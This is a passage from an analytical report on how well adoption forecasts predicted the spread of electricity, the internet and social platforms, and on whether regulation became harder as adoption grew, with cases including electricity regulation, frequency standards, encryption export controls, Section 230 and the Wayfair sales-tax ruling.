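They also used Bayesian methods, which start from a range of plausible parameter values, called a prior, and adjust it as data arrive. Maier and Scherer (2026) explain in *Predicting future insurance markets* that all the usual ways of estimating the Bass model are unreliable when there are few observations, so forecasters borrow information from similar products or expert judgement until the new product has a record of its own. The limit that Baek and colleagues proved does not apply to forecasts that use this borrowed information.

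The resulting forecasts were typically accurate to within a factor of two, even from the 5% starting point and decades ahead. This is remarkably accurate compared with Wagenvoort's simulations of plain curve-fitting, but still coarse for picking a threshold, since a forecast of 30% of households would be consistent with anything from 15% to 60%. Because the thesis scores forecasts by their median error, a large minority, perhaps close to half, probably missed by more than a factor of two.

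The test was also not entirely blind. The researchers estimated β and a second shared parameter, which describes how errors persist from one year to the next, using the complete records of all 120 technologies, including the years they later hid. They think this matters little because the same two values apply to every technology. That is reasonable, but only a test on new technologies would settle it.

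The researchers widened their forecast ranges for solar and wind power because back-tests showed that the method was less accurate than it would be if technologies followed the model exactly. The thesis gives a 90% range for world solar output in 2050 of 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year, a 36-fold difference. The working paper gives 18 to 290. A forecast of household adoption should have a narrower range, because adoption cannot pass 100%, while solar output depends on how much energy the world uses as well as on solar's share of it.

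Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, doubt that growth in these technologies follows a smooth curve. In national records they found long periods of fairly steady growth interrupted by pulses, and they based their projections on the experience of countries that adopted early. Labmate Online's *AI ‘time machine’ models wind and solar growth gap* reports that their model reproduced the past decade when they applied it to historical data. A decade is longer than many lead times, but the test covered only two technologies, both of which had already taken off.

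These error rates don't all measure the same thing, so it would be a mistake to rank them against one another. The 47% for solar households is for new buyers per quarter, Van den Bulte and Lilien's 20% is for the ceiling, and the factor of two is for the level of adoption at later dates. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (2026) warns against treating totals, yearly additions and market shares as interchangeable, and says that overconfident curve-fitting is especially likely for technologies in their early phase.

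### The products that are missing

A forecast of a technology's ceiling can be back-tested only on data that reach the ceiling, and most such data come from products that succeeded. Parvin and colleagues used only matured technologies. Wagenvoort and colleagues selected 120 technologies from a collection of 1,362 data series, requiring each to have reached at least 80% of its estimated ceiling. They excluded many of the other series because they were duplicates, too short or of poor quality, so they weren't only removing failed technologies. Even so, they acknowledge an inevitable bias towards historically successful technologies, which they say could make forecasts for other technologies less accurate.

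Statistical offices and trade associations have little reason to keep counting a product that stalls at 6% of households, even though its curve has a ceiling and could in principle go into the sample. Researchers also tend to study growth. MacRae found fewer records of declining technologies than of spreading ones, and linked the neglect of decline to a "pro-innovation bias" in the field.

Back-tests that include only products with complete adoption records can understate forecast error. Suppose, for example, that 100 products each reach 5% of households, and that 30 go on to reach 50% while the other 70 stall below 10%. If only the 30 have complete records, a forecaster who predicts 50% for every product will score perfectly in the back-test despite being wrong about 70 of the 100. Leaving out the overestimates makes underestimation look like the normal error.

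Selection can't explain all of the downward bias, because the bias also appears in simulations, where no products were selected for their success. But a simulated curve at 5% of its ceiling will, by construction, grow twenty-fold. An analyst studying a product in 5% of households doesn't know whether that is 5% of the ceiling or 80% of it. If it is 80%, a correction designed for products at 5% of their ceiling would lead the analyst to forecast a mass market for a niche product.

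The back-tests leave out nearly all the products that stalled, so they can't show how often a forecast of wide adoption would be a false alarm. How much this matters depends on what an authority does with the forecast. A trigger already written into law does little harm if the product stalls, because it never fires and nobody has to comply with anything. But restricting a product at 5% adoption because it is forecast to reach 50% burdens firms and users whether or not the growth arrives.

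## Electricity: strong regulation after mass adoption

Electricity is a good first case because governments in more than one country tried to control it at several stages of its growth, and researchers later scored the accuracy of some of the forecasts.

### Homes and farms

Thomas Edison's company opened the first commercial central power station in the United States, on Pearl Street in New York, in September 1882. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, the station had 59 customers at first and more than 500 by 1884. Household figures for the next few decades are patchy, but the number of electricians gives a rough idea of how fast electricity spread. It rose from about 1,200 in 1880 to 50,717 in 1900 and 120,241 in 1910.

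Household adoption grew fastest after the First World War. Shmoop's study guide *The 1920s Statistics* puts the share of homes with electricity at 35% in 1920 and 68% in 1929. The 1940 census, the first to ask about lighting, found electric lights in 78.7% of occupied homes.

Farms were far behind, with 2% electrified in 1920 and 9% in 1929. In *Electrifying the Countryside*, the engineer Morris Cooke (1935) put much of the blame on the power companies, which treated the farmer as a small household customer instead of a potential buyer of power and held back from extending their lines. The companies had some reason to hesitate, since Lehmann and Kingsley (1929), in *Electric Power for the Farm*, expected farmers to be slow to buy equipment until somebody showed them that it paid. In 1935 the federal government set up the Rural Electrification Administration to lend money for rural lines,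 and by 1940 about a third of farms had electricity.

A logistic curve fitted to the national figures would have underestimated how far electricity would spread. With readings of 35% for 1920, 68% for 1930 (the 1929 figure, moved by a year) and 78.7% for 1940, the three-reading formula gives a ceiling of about 81%. Nearly every American household has electricity today, so the estimate is almost a fifth too low, even though the data run well past the midpoint. That error is only just within the 20% that Debecker and Modis promise for data covering half the curve.

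The formula fails because the national share combined two adoption curves: towns were close to full adoption when farms had barely started. The Depression slowed both. An analyst in 1940 would have expected a trigger set at 90% of homes never to be reached.

Adoption figures also depend on whether they count people or homes. *An Electrical Nation*, a newspaper item, reported that 62% of Americans lived in wired homes at the end of 1928, six points below the share of homes that were wired a year later. Part of that gap is a year's growth, and part may be because farm households were larger. A rule triggered at 65% adoption would need to specify whether the threshold applies to people or homes.

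### What the 1920s expected

Forecasters in the 1920s mostly predicted how much electricity people would use, because utilities had to plan for that, and seldom predicted what share of homes would have it. Murray (1921), in *A Superpower System for the Region Between Boston and Washington*, forecast that utilities in that region would have to supply 31 billion kilowatt-hours in 1930, and calculated that a single coordinated system could do so for $239 million a year less than separate companies. Nobody built the system as he proposed it, so the saving can't be checked. The load forecast is at least plausible, since it is a little over a third of what the whole country generated for public use in 1928.

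Murray was also hardly a neutral forecaster. Hughes's *Managing Change* describes consulting engineers of this period who acted as entrepreneurs and saw finance and political power as ways to bring a technology into use. Murray fits this description well. He had campaigned for Congress to fund the study, and 36 companies and individuals from the region's utilities and industries contributed another $26,000.

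*The Age of the Dynamo*, an undated newspaper item that seems to come from the same decade, includes an estimate of the ceiling on household electricity use. A firm of utility engineers had calculated that 80% of potential household consumption was still untapped. The average home was using about 400 kilowatt-hours a year, so the estimate implies a ceiling of at most 2,000. American homes now average more than 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year.

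The engineers made this estimate without fitting a curve. They went through the uses of electricity one by one and judged how much room each had left to grow, from 33% for lighting to 98% for water heaters. The method seems sensible, but it could only cover devices that already existed, and household air conditioning was not yet one of them. The resulting ceiling was too low by a factor of five, so an estimate based on outside knowledge can have the same downward bias as early curve-fitting.

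### From state commissions to the 1935 Act

Wisconsin and New York gave state commissions power over electric companies' rates and service in 1907, and most other states had followed by the early 1920s. Only 35% of homes had electricity by 1920, so most homes were still without it when the first two states acted. This looks like the early, easy control that Collingridge thought possible but hard to justify.

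But the industry had asked for regulation. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electric company, called for state regulation in an 1898 speech to the industry's trade association. He preferred a state commission and a protected monopoly to competing franchises or a takeover by the city. Regulation came easily in 1907 largely because the companies wanted it, and low adoption may have mattered little.

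The commissions then lost control for a reason that also had little to do with the number of wired homes. Holding companies, which exist to own shares in other companies, bought local utilities across many states and formed layers of ownership. A state commission could set the local utility's rates but had little power over a parent company in another state that charged the utility for loans and services. In 1927 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not regulate the price of electricity sold across its border. Of the three meanings of "too late", lack of legal authority applies here, and only Congress could supply that authority.

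An attempt at stronger control failed in the mid-1920s, when about half of American homes had electricity. Governor Gifford Pinchot of Pennsylvania commissioned the Giant Power survey, which Cooke directed. Its 1925 report called for tighter regulation of transmission and distribution and for rural electrification, but the state legislature blocked its recommendations.

Ten years later Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act. Roughly 70% of homes then had electricity, judging by figures of 68% in 1929 and 78.7% in 1940. The Act made holding companies register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, and required the commission to limit each group, with some exceptions, to a single connected system. The companies fought the Act in court for years, but the Supreme Court upheld the breakup provisions in 1946, and the commission had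 dismantled most of the large groups by the early 1950s. The most drastic control in the industry's history therefore took effect when more than three-quarters of homes had electricity.

Stronger control failed when about half of homes had electricity and succeeded when about 70% did, which is the opposite of what the infeasibility claim predicts. Wider adoption may have helped a little, because more voters were paying electricity bills, but other changes seem to matter more. Insull's group of holding companies collapsed in 1932 and ruined many small investors. The Federal Trade Commission had been investigating the holding companies since 1928 and had published a long record of abuses, and the 1932 election brought in a Congress and a president willing to act on it.

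The breakup was feasible because there were few holding companies, their plants and wires could not move, and the law could work without households changing anything. This fits Parson's observation that control depends on the number of places where a regulator can intervene.

The case is weaker evidence than it looks for other kinds of controls, though, because nobody tried to reduce the use of electricity or take it away from people who had it. Requiring tens of millions of households to give up electric light in 1935 might well have been infeasible, and we can't learn from this history at what level of adoption it became so.

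### Britain's fourteen frequencies

Technical standards are a harder test, because changing one means changing equipment people already own. The frequency of an alternating current is the number of cycles it completes per second. Engineers can't connect networks with different frequencies without costly converters, and many motors turn at the wrong speed if the frequency changes.

Britain's first laws on electricity treated it like gas lighting and confined each supplier to the area of a single local authority. By 1926, Viscount Peel told the House of Lords, the authorised suppliers were generating at fourteen different frequencies from some 600 stations (Hansard, 1926). Wilfrid Ashley, the minister of transport, illustrated the waste by telling the Commons that 32 of the authorised suppliers' stations produced half the output, while 462 produced the other half.

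Parliament had first tried a voluntary approach. The government's 1919 bill contained compulsory powers, but the final Act relied on agreement between suppliers. IESIS's *Principles for the formulation of policy for the Electricity System* attributes the Act's weakness to opposition in the Lords. In seven years, this approach produced three joint authorities and four advisory boards.

The Electricity (Supply) Act of 1926 created a Central Electricity Board to build a national grid and direct the most efficient stations. The Board could require suppliers to change frequency, but it had to pay for the change, including altering or replacing customers' equipment. A levy on the whole industry would then repay the Board, on the reasoning that everyone gained from a common standard.

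The estimated cost of standardising frequencies more than doubled in six years. In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Electricity (Supply) Bill*, Ashley put the capital for the scheme at £25 million, or £33.5 million with standardisation, which leaves about £8.5 million for converting the frequencies. By May 1932 the official estimate for the conversion was £19 million, or £16.3 million net, and the Board had paid out about £5.3 million of it (Hansard, 1932). The £19 million was close to the £18.2 million of contracts that the Board had signed for the grid itself by January 1931 (Hansard, 1931).

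The areas that had adopted electricity early had the most to convert. The North East was the first part of the country with a proper network, and it ran at 40 cycles (Picture Stockton Archive, *North Tees A Power Station and Cross Section*, 2015). Peel called the Newcastle area the most fully electrified in Britain, with 600 kilowatt-hours a head against a national average of 155. The national standard became 50 cycles, so the North East had to change. The Board refused to pay to convert Chelmsford, because the change wasn't essential to its scheme and the town would gain more from the grid than the conversion would cost (Hansard, 1929).

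Collingridge's dilemma does describe what happened here. Delay made the change more expensive, and further delay would have raised the cost again. Public supply per head rose more than fivefold between 1925–26 and 1944–45. If the cost of conversion had risen in proportion, which is a crude assumption, it would have reached about £100 million by the end of the war. Japan never standardised its frequency, and its eastern half still runs at 50 cycles and its western half at 60.

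Britain could still convert because the government was willing to pay. The minister expected the scheme as a whole to save consumers £44 million a year by 1940, against a one-off cost of £19 million for standardisation. IESIS reports that the grid was largely complete by the end of 1935, and that spare generating plant had fallen from 80% to about 15% by 1938. Coleman (2019), in *Security of Supply*, argues that the state cared more about keeping power flowing through strikes, sabotage and air attack than about efficiency. If so, it might have been willing to pay more than the savings justified.

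The forecast behind the Act was good. A committee under Lord Weir had based its plan on consumption reaching 500 units a head in fifteen years, and Ashley told the Commons this would be a rise from 200. Members called out that he had just given the current figure as 118. The 118 figure covered only the authorised suppliers, while the 200 was a rough estimate that included factories and others that generated their own power.

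How the forecast turned out depends on the same distinction. Hansard (1946) gives public supply as 330 units a head in 1935–36 and 692 in 1944–45. At a steady growth rate, it would have reached about 500 in 1940–41, excluding private generation, so the forecast was probably somewhat low. Figures from 1936 also suggest this. The planners had allowed for 385 units a head that year, but the Poverty Bay Herald's *Electricity in Britain* (1936) reported that the country would soon need about 430, 12% more.

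The forecast was very accurate for one that spanned the Depression and the start of a world war. One likely reason is that other countries had already gone further. American public supply was 479 units a head in 1926, so the committee was in effect predicting that Britain would take fifteen years to reach the current American level. The other reason is that the Act made electricity cheaper and easier to get, so the plan built on the forecast helped create the demand it predicted. This is Collingridge's hedging circle, although in this case most people would call the result a success.

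### American demand after 1973

Few forecasters check their old forecasts. In *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling*, Koomey, Craig and colleagues (2003) call this lack of historical perspective one of the most striking things about forecasters. The American energy forecasts of the 1960s and 1970s are an exception, because so many ran to 2000 that later researchers could score them together.

Until 1973, American electricity use had grown by about 7% a year for decades, doubling every ten years, and utilities planned for that growth to continue. At that rate, use would have multiplied about sixfold between 1973 and 2000, but it only doubled. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us*, trace the slowdown to the oil embargo of 1973 and the price shock of 1979, after which growth fell to a few per cent a year.

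The same thing happened with total energy use, where the scores are more exact. The table compares four forecasts for the year 2000 with actual use of 103 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules).

| Forecasters | Year of forecast | Forecast for 2000, exajoules | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsberg and others, middle case | 1963 | 141 | 37% too high |
| Dupree and West, US government | 1972 | 201 | 95% too high |
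| Dupree, revised after the embargo | 1975 | 172 | 67% too high |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 | 63% too high |

Actual use was at the very bottom of the range of dozens of forecasts in a government review. Almost all the forecasters had thought use that low was implausible, so their error bars were wrong as well as their central estimates.

The forecasters mostly assumed that past relationships would hold. Energy use had risen in step with the economy for decades, so Dupree and West projected that it would grow 3.6% a year. It actually grew a little over 1% a year. Chauncey Starr noticed that the share of energy used to make electricity had been growing by 2.6% a year and projected that it would reach 50% by 2000. The actual share was 33%. A share can't pass 100%, so its growth had to slow eventually, but Starr's projection did not include a ceiling. Forecasters who fit curves with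 a ceiling tend to set it too low.

Higher prices can't fully explain the slowdown. Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices close to those of 2000, and their forecast was still more than 60% too high. Their model relied on past behaviour and had no good way to represent the invention of more efficient equipment. Some forecasters also had a reason to predict high demand. In 1962, the Atomic Energy Commission published a forecast of steep growth in electricity demand to make the case for nuclear power stations.

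The 1963 forecast shows how a back-test can mislead. Its figure for 1980 was almost exactly right, so it would have passed a back-test that year. But the forecast had been too low through the 1960s, and its 1980 figure was close only because the embargo, which nobody had foreseen, slowed growth. By 1980 growth was already below the forecast rate, and the error widened for the next twenty years. Because the forecast was first too low and then too high, no fixed adjustment up or down would have corrected it.

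Overestimating demand was expensive because power stations take many years to build, so utilities had to commit money long before they knew what demand would be. By the 1980s, utilities had stopped ordering new nuclear plants. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities in the Pacific Northwest, started five reactors, finished one, and in 1983 defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two of the others. Collingridge's hedging circle did not prevent investors' losses, partly because the new plants cost far more than their promoters had predicted and the power was no longer cheap.

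Two forecasts did much better. In 1976 Amory Lovins, an advocate of energy efficiency, published a scenario that came close to actual energy use in 2000, although it wrongly showed use falling by then and nuclear power disappearing. The California Energy Commission correctly expected electricity growth to slow. Nearly every household in the Sacramento valley had air conditioning by the late 1970s, so air conditioning could add little more growth. The number of homes gave the commission an independent ceiling on adoption, and it had good reason to think adoption had reached that ceiling.

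Officials at the time would have struggled to pick these out. In one survey, nearly 200 energy experts graded the decade's leading studies. Those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave Lovins an E for analytical quality, the lowest grade, while those who favoured conservation gave him an A−. William Ascher reviewed forecasting methods in 1978 and concluded that nobody had decent guidelines for choosing among them. Craig and colleagues still quoted him on this in 2002.

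The Californian success also depended partly on how people used the forecast. Lawmakers used the analysis in state, and later federal, efficiency rules. Those rules cut demand, and utilities cancelled many planned power stations. Saturation alone would not have been enough if Californians had cooled their homes further or built much bigger ones.

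## The internet: explosive forecasts and uneven loss of control

Electricity took 38 years from its first commercial station to reach 35% of American homes. The share of Americans using the internet rose from under 1% in 1990 to 36% in 1999 and 95% in 2024, according to FRED's *Internet users for the United States*, a World Bank series republished by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The world has followed about sixteen years behind. FRED's *Internet users for the World* shows a rise from 7% in 2000 to 43% in 2016, the level the United States had reached in 2000. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, now estimates that 76% of the world's population, or 6.3 billion people, use the internet.

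### Collapse, and doubling every hundred days

In December 1995 Robert Metcalfe, who had developed the Ethernet standard for linking office computers, predicted in *InfoWorld* that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse" (column archived by Elon University). His eleven reasons included the network's poor handling of overloads and flat-rate pricing that could never pay for new capacity. The share of Americans using the internet rose from 9% to 16% in 1996. In April 1997 Metcalfe ate the column in front of about 1,000 people (Metcalfe 1997, *Eating My Collapse Column*). Bradner (1997), in *Was Bob a year too early?*, pointed out that the internet is a collection of providers, so serious trouble at one or more of them would not bring down the whole network.

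Metcalfe was most wrong about investment. Investors paid for far more capacity than anyone needed, partly because they believed the opposite forecast, that traffic was doubling every three months or every 100 days. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US communications regulator, repeated a version of this claim. James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3, cited it to financial analysts in 2000 as proof that the supply of optical fibre could not meet demand.

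Andrew Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, showed with simple arithmetic that traffic could not have doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000. At that rate, it would have grown 16-fold each year and almost 17 million-fold over the whole period. American backbone networks carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994, so by the end of 2000 traffic would have averaged 1.5 million bits per second around the clock for each of 500 million users. Most of those users had modems that ran at 28,000 bits per second at best, and used them for less than an hour a day.

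Traffic did double every three or four months in 1995 and 1996, but it roughly doubled each year before and after that. It therefore grew between 1,000-fold and 4,000-fold over the six years, so the popular claim was too high by a factor of at least 4,000. Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, found that one report based its claim of 1,000% annual growth on data no newer than the end of 1996, when the rapid growth was ending.

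The claim lasted partly because nobody outside the industry could easily check it. The US National Science Foundation had funded the backbone until the end of 1994 and measured its traffic well, but most of the commercial providers that took over did not publish their traffic figures. A governance trigger based on traffic would have lacked reliable data after 1994, just as growth took off.

### Forecasts of users

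Forecasts of the number of users were closer, but varied too widely to be of much help. *Inside the Internet's staggering growth* (Gopal, 2015) reports the ITU's figure for 2000 as 400 million people. The table compares that figure with five forecasts from the 1990s.

| Forecaster | Users in 2000 | Error | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projections cited by Charles Swett, a US defence official | 100 million | 75% too low | Elon University |
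| Morgan Stanley, an investment bank | 152 million | 62% too low | Tech Monitor |
| Vinton Cerf, an internet pioneer | at least 300 million | 25% too low | Elon University |
| Predictions endorsed by Alan Meckler, who ran an internet business | 700 million or more | 75% too high | Elon University |
| John Naisbitt, a futurist | possibly 1 billion | 150% too high | Elon University |

The highest forecast is ten times the lowest. Cerf's was the best, and it was strictly correct because he said "at least", but a legislator in 1995 had no good way to know he was the one to believe. The consultancy Forrester Research did worse over a shorter period, forecasting in 1995 that there would be 34.9 million users by 1998, when the real number was over 100 million. The journalist Evan Schwartz, whom Elon University quotes, complained in 1999 that such low estimates had let companies think they could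 safely wait. A government could have drawn the same conclusion.

Forecasters disagreed even about how many people were already using the internet. In July 1998 the research firm eMarketer counted about 60 million users worldwide, according to Internet News' *60 Million Net Users Worldwide* (1998), while the World Bank series implies about three times as many. New Networks lists American estimates from the summer of 1996 that range from 10.4 million people who used the internet to 50 million adults who had access to it. Both could have been right, because one measured use and the other measured access. The larger estimate would already have met a trigger set at 10% of Americans, while the smaller would have been less than half the number required.

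Forecasts for 2005 were better. That year 15.6% of the world's population, about a billion people, used the internet. Press's *The State of the Internet* reports a 1999 projection of 717 million users, about 30% too low. Computerworld's *global net population heads one billion* reports a later projection of 1.17 billion, about 15% too high. The same article's forecast of 214 million users in the United States was only about 6% too high. When it was made, more than four in ten Americans were already online and the size of the population limited further growth, so there was less room for error.

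Forecasts made after a technology's early stage can also be wrong. *100% Internet Penetration*, a page of collected forecasts, shows that in April 2017 eMarketer expected the share of the world's population using the internet to rise from 44.6% in 2016 to 52.2% in 2020. In the World Bank series, it rose from 42.9% to 59.3%, more than twice the growth. The pandemic may explain part of the gap, but the World Bank figure was already well above the forecast by 2019. A year earlier, eMarketer had forecast 54.6% for 2020, so its newer forecast was less accurate.

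### Ceilings that the internet passed

Researchers who fitted curves to the internet's growth mostly used counts of hosts, which are computers with an address on the network. Rai, Ravichandran and Samaddar found in 1998 that an exponential curve, which has no ceiling, outperformed two S-curves on data up to January 1994, but they warned that it would eventually forecast too many hosts. In June 1998 Shuster's *Diffusion of Network Innovation* fitted a logistic curve and forecast a ceiling of about 39 million hosts early in the next century, but the count passed 43 million in January 1999.

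In *E-Market Infrastructure Planning and Internet Growth*, Samaddar, Nargundkar and Chatterjee (2002) fitted three growth curves to 70 quarterly counts of internet hosts, ending in early 1999, and kept eight later quarters to test them. The logistic curve explained 99.81% of the variation in the data and put the ceiling at 101 million hosts. The Gompertz curve, an S-curve that rises fastest at 37% of its ceiling, explained 99.77% and put the ceiling at 2.6 billion, about 26 times higher. The logistic curve fitted slightly better, but its ceiling was already too low when the paper came out, because the count was 110 million by January 2001.

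The Gompertz curve was the preferred model because it predicted the held-back quarters best, and it did very well for a decade. It forecast 962 million hosts for March 2012, and the survey used to fit it counted about 890 million that January. But the count then stalled at around a billion, far below the forecast ceiling, even though billions more people had yet to come online. Many phones and home computers share an address with others, so the survey missed them. The host count had stopped being a good measure of adoption, and no test on past data could have shown that this would happen.

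Modis (2005), in *The end of the internet rush*, used data on internet users to argue that growth was slowing everywhere, at 68% of the population in the United States, 45% in Europe and 8% in the rest of the world. He concluded that the boom was over and that significant growth in the rest of the world was a couple of decades away. The polling firm Ipsos also saw a slowdown that year, reporting in *Internet Adoption Slowing* that the online population had grown by 5%, but it interviewed people in only 12 leading markets. Modis was nearly right about the United States for a decade, since the recorded share was still only 75% in 2015. It then rises to 86% in a single year, which looks more like a change of survey than 35 million Americans going online. He was badly wrong about the rest of the world. Worldwide use rose from 16% in 2005 to 40% in 2015, and most of the new users lived outside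 the United States and Europe.

The three-reading formula goes wrong in the same way. World use of 6.7% in 2000, 15.6% in 2005 and 28.5% in 2010 gives a ceiling of 50%. The last reading is more than half of that, so an analyst in 2010 would have thought that Debecker and Modis's rule of thumb applied and that the ceiling was right to within 20%. World use passed 50% in 2019 and is now one and a half times the forecast ceiling. As with American towns and farms, the total combines places at very different stages. In 2026, 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. APNIC's *Life on the Internet adoption curve* (2026) suggests that much of the internet is probably near saturation, which is more plausible for high-income countries than for low-income ones.

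### Encryption

Three American disputes show whether the internet became harder to control as these numbers rose. The table gives the share of people online at five points during the disputes.

| Event | Year | US use | World use |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American programmer gives away a strong encryption program | 1991 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| The Supreme Court stops states from making distant sellers collect sales tax | 1992 | 1.7% | 0.1% |
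| Congress passes Section 230, which protects online services from liability | 1996 | 16.4% | 1.3% |
| The United States drops most limits on exporting strong encryption | 2000 | 43.1% | 6.7% |
| The Supreme Court lets states make distant sellers collect sales tax | 2018 | 88.5% | 48.6% |

In the early 1990s US law treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies needed a licence to export it, and the government generally allowed only weak 40-bit keys in exported mass-market software. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal investigators pursued him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed books and anyone overseas could scan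 the pages and rebuild the program.

By 1999 foreign companies were selling hundreds of encryption products. That May, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, a federal appeals court ruled that the limits on publishing source code violated free speech, though it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In January 2000 the government let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a one-time review.

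Few people were using strong encryption at that point, even though more than a third of Americans were online. Press cites estimates of just over 46,000 secure web servers in the world's richer countries in August 1999, about 95% of the total, and 4.9 million websites in June, so only about one site in a hundred had a secure server. This count leaves out people who used PGP, but that was a program for enthusiasts. Low adoption had not kept encryption controllable, because the government lost the ability to keep PGP out of foreign hands in 1991, when the first copy left the country.

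The US government could still control companies. Through most of the 1990s Netscape and Microsoft followed the export rules and shipped browsers with weaker encryption abroad, and the government could have kept making them do so. It relaxed the rules mainly because American firms were losing sales to foreign competitors, while the rules did little to stop anyone with a serious reason to hide messages, who could get strong encryption for free. Many web servers still accepted the weak export keys in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could use this to break supposedly secure connections.

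### Section 230

In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it acted as a publisher by moderating its message boards. The ruling penalized companies for moderating, so in February 1996 Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which says that courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of what its users post. In 1997 a federal appeals court decided that Section 230 protected America Online even after it had been told about a defamatory post, and other courts followed.

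This is the early, easy decision that Collingridge thought possible, made when about one in six Americans was online. The law has lasted, and Congress substantially narrowed it only once in its first 25 years, by adding an exception for sex trafficking in 2018. Donald Trump and Joe Biden both called for its repeal in 2020, but it was not repealed. In 2023 the Supreme Court heard a case about whether the law covers algorithmic recommendations, but decided the case without answering that question.

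Congress can still amend Section 230 by ordinary vote, as it did in 2018, so the obstacles to changing it are political and economic. Thousands of companies rely on its protection, judges have built 30 years of precedent on it, and some critics want platforms to remove more harmful posts while others want them to remove fewer. Widespread adoption of the internet has helped entrench the rule as well as the technology, because the companies that depend on the rule are now among the largest in the world.

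A better forecast of scale would probably not have changed the decision. The section's text describes the rapid growth of online services and aims to protect it, so a forecast that the internet would reach nearly everyone would have strengthened the case for passing the section. Congress lacked a forecast of how the services would change, including that automated feeds would choose what billions of people see, and adoption curves don't show such changes.

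An expiry date might not have forced Congress to look again. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred new taxes on internet access for only three years, but Congress kept renewing the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

### Sales tax on distant sellers

In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled in *Quill v. North Dakota*, a case about mail-order office supplies, that a state could not make a seller collect its sales tax unless the seller had a physical presence there. Buyers legally owed the tax, but few paid it, so the rule gave online shops a price advantage for a quarter century. The Court had pointed out that Congress could change the rule. The Senate passed a bill to do so in 2013, but the House never voted on it.

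South Dakota challenged *Quill* in 2016 with a law that applied to sellers with more than $100,000 of sales or 200 transactions a year in the state. In *South Dakota v. Wayfair*, in June 2018, the Court overruled *Quill* by five votes to four. The majority noted that under 2% of Americans had internet access in 1992, compared with about 89% in 2018. In dissent, Chief Justice Roberts made Collingridge's argument about entrenchment. He said that online commerce had grown up around the old rule and that only Congress should risk disturbing it.

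The control worked quickly. Within 18 months, 43 of the 45 states with a statewide sales tax required distant sellers to collect it, and the last, Missouri, followed in 2023. Most states also made marketplaces such as Amazon collect the tax for the small sellers who use them. The sellers were identifiable companies with bank accounts, and they already took payment and a delivery address for every order, so adding the tax mostly required software changes.

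Even the threshold was easy to correct. The 200-transaction count applied to tiny businesses selling cheap goods, and South Dakota dropped it in 2023. But during the delay, states lost billions of dollars a year that they could not recover, and shops that closed because of the price difference did not reopen.

### Copies, precedents and firms

These cases show no common level of adoption at which control fails. The US failed to keep encryption from spreading abroad when about 1% of Americans were online, and states succeeded in taxing distant sellers when 88% were. The outcomes depended more on what each rule had to act on than on how many people were online. Anyone could copy an encryption program for free, so the government could not contain it after its first release. Section 230's protection rests on a statute and precedent, which Congress can undo if it is willing to accept the consequences.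 Sales tax collection depended on companies that handle payments, which states can find and fine.

Three cases can't prove a rule, especially when all three are American and were chosen by someone who already knew how they ended. The pattern is useful only if other cases could contradict it. One such case would be a government suppressing a freely copied program after its release without going through any company. Another would be a large firm that could not be made to comply, even though it had assets in a country with clear legal power over it. The most damaging would be the same kind of control, applied to the same kind of firm, working below some level of adoption and failing above it, because the infeasibility claim predicts that result.

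File-sharing fits the pattern. The music service Napster had tens of millions of users in 2001, but a court order could shut it down because it ran a central index. Later systems without a central index were much harder to stop. Images of child abuse fit less well, because police limit their spread by prosecuting people who hold them and pressing companies to remove them, even though the images are as easy to copy as any program. Copying makes complete control impossible, but a state willing to spend heavily and punish severely can still achieve partial control.

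New York City imposed stronger control on ride-hailing after the services had spread, even though Uber had earlier used its customers to resist regulation. In 2015 the mayor dropped a plan to cap Uber's growth after the company enlisted them in a campaign against it. In 2018, when many more New Yorkers were using such services, the city capped new vehicles. Stronger control had also followed wider adoption with the American electricity companies. One city is weak evidence, though, and social platforms are a harder test because they too are identifiable firms. A fairer study would list every internet control that Congress and the states passed between, say, 1995 and 2005, record what each one had to act on and how many people were online, and only then check which ones worked.

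## Social platforms: failed forecasts and late regulation

Social platforms should be easier to control than encryption software, because each belongs to a company that a government can identify, sue and fine. But their use is harder to forecast than the use of electricity, because people can abandon a platform within months, while a house wired for power almost always stays wired. Forecasters therefore have to predict how many users will leave as well as how many will join. News Corp bought the social network MySpace for $580 million in 2005, while it was growing fast, and sold it for $35 million in 2011, after it had lost its popularity.

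### A forecast of Facebook's collapse

In January 2014 two Princeton researchers used the fall of MySpace to forecast the fall of Facebook. Cannarella and Spechler (2014), in *Epidemiological modeling of online social network dynamics*, treated joining a network as an infection and leaving it as a recovery. They divided a fixed population, N, into people who might join (S), current users (I), and people who have left or refuse to join (R):

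S' = −βIS/N

I' = βIS/N − νIR/N

R' = νIR/N

Here β is the rate at which contact with users draws new people in, and ν is the rate at which contact with people who have left draws users out. In the standard epidemic model, patients recover on their own after a typical time. Cannarella and Spechler changed this, arguing that people leave a network because their friends are leaving and that nobody joins planning to leave after a set period.

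With that change, the collapse follows from the equations, and the data could affect only its timing. If even one person has left or refused to join at the start, R can only grow, and nobody returns from it. Cannarella and Spechler acknowledged that all networks eventually decline in their model.

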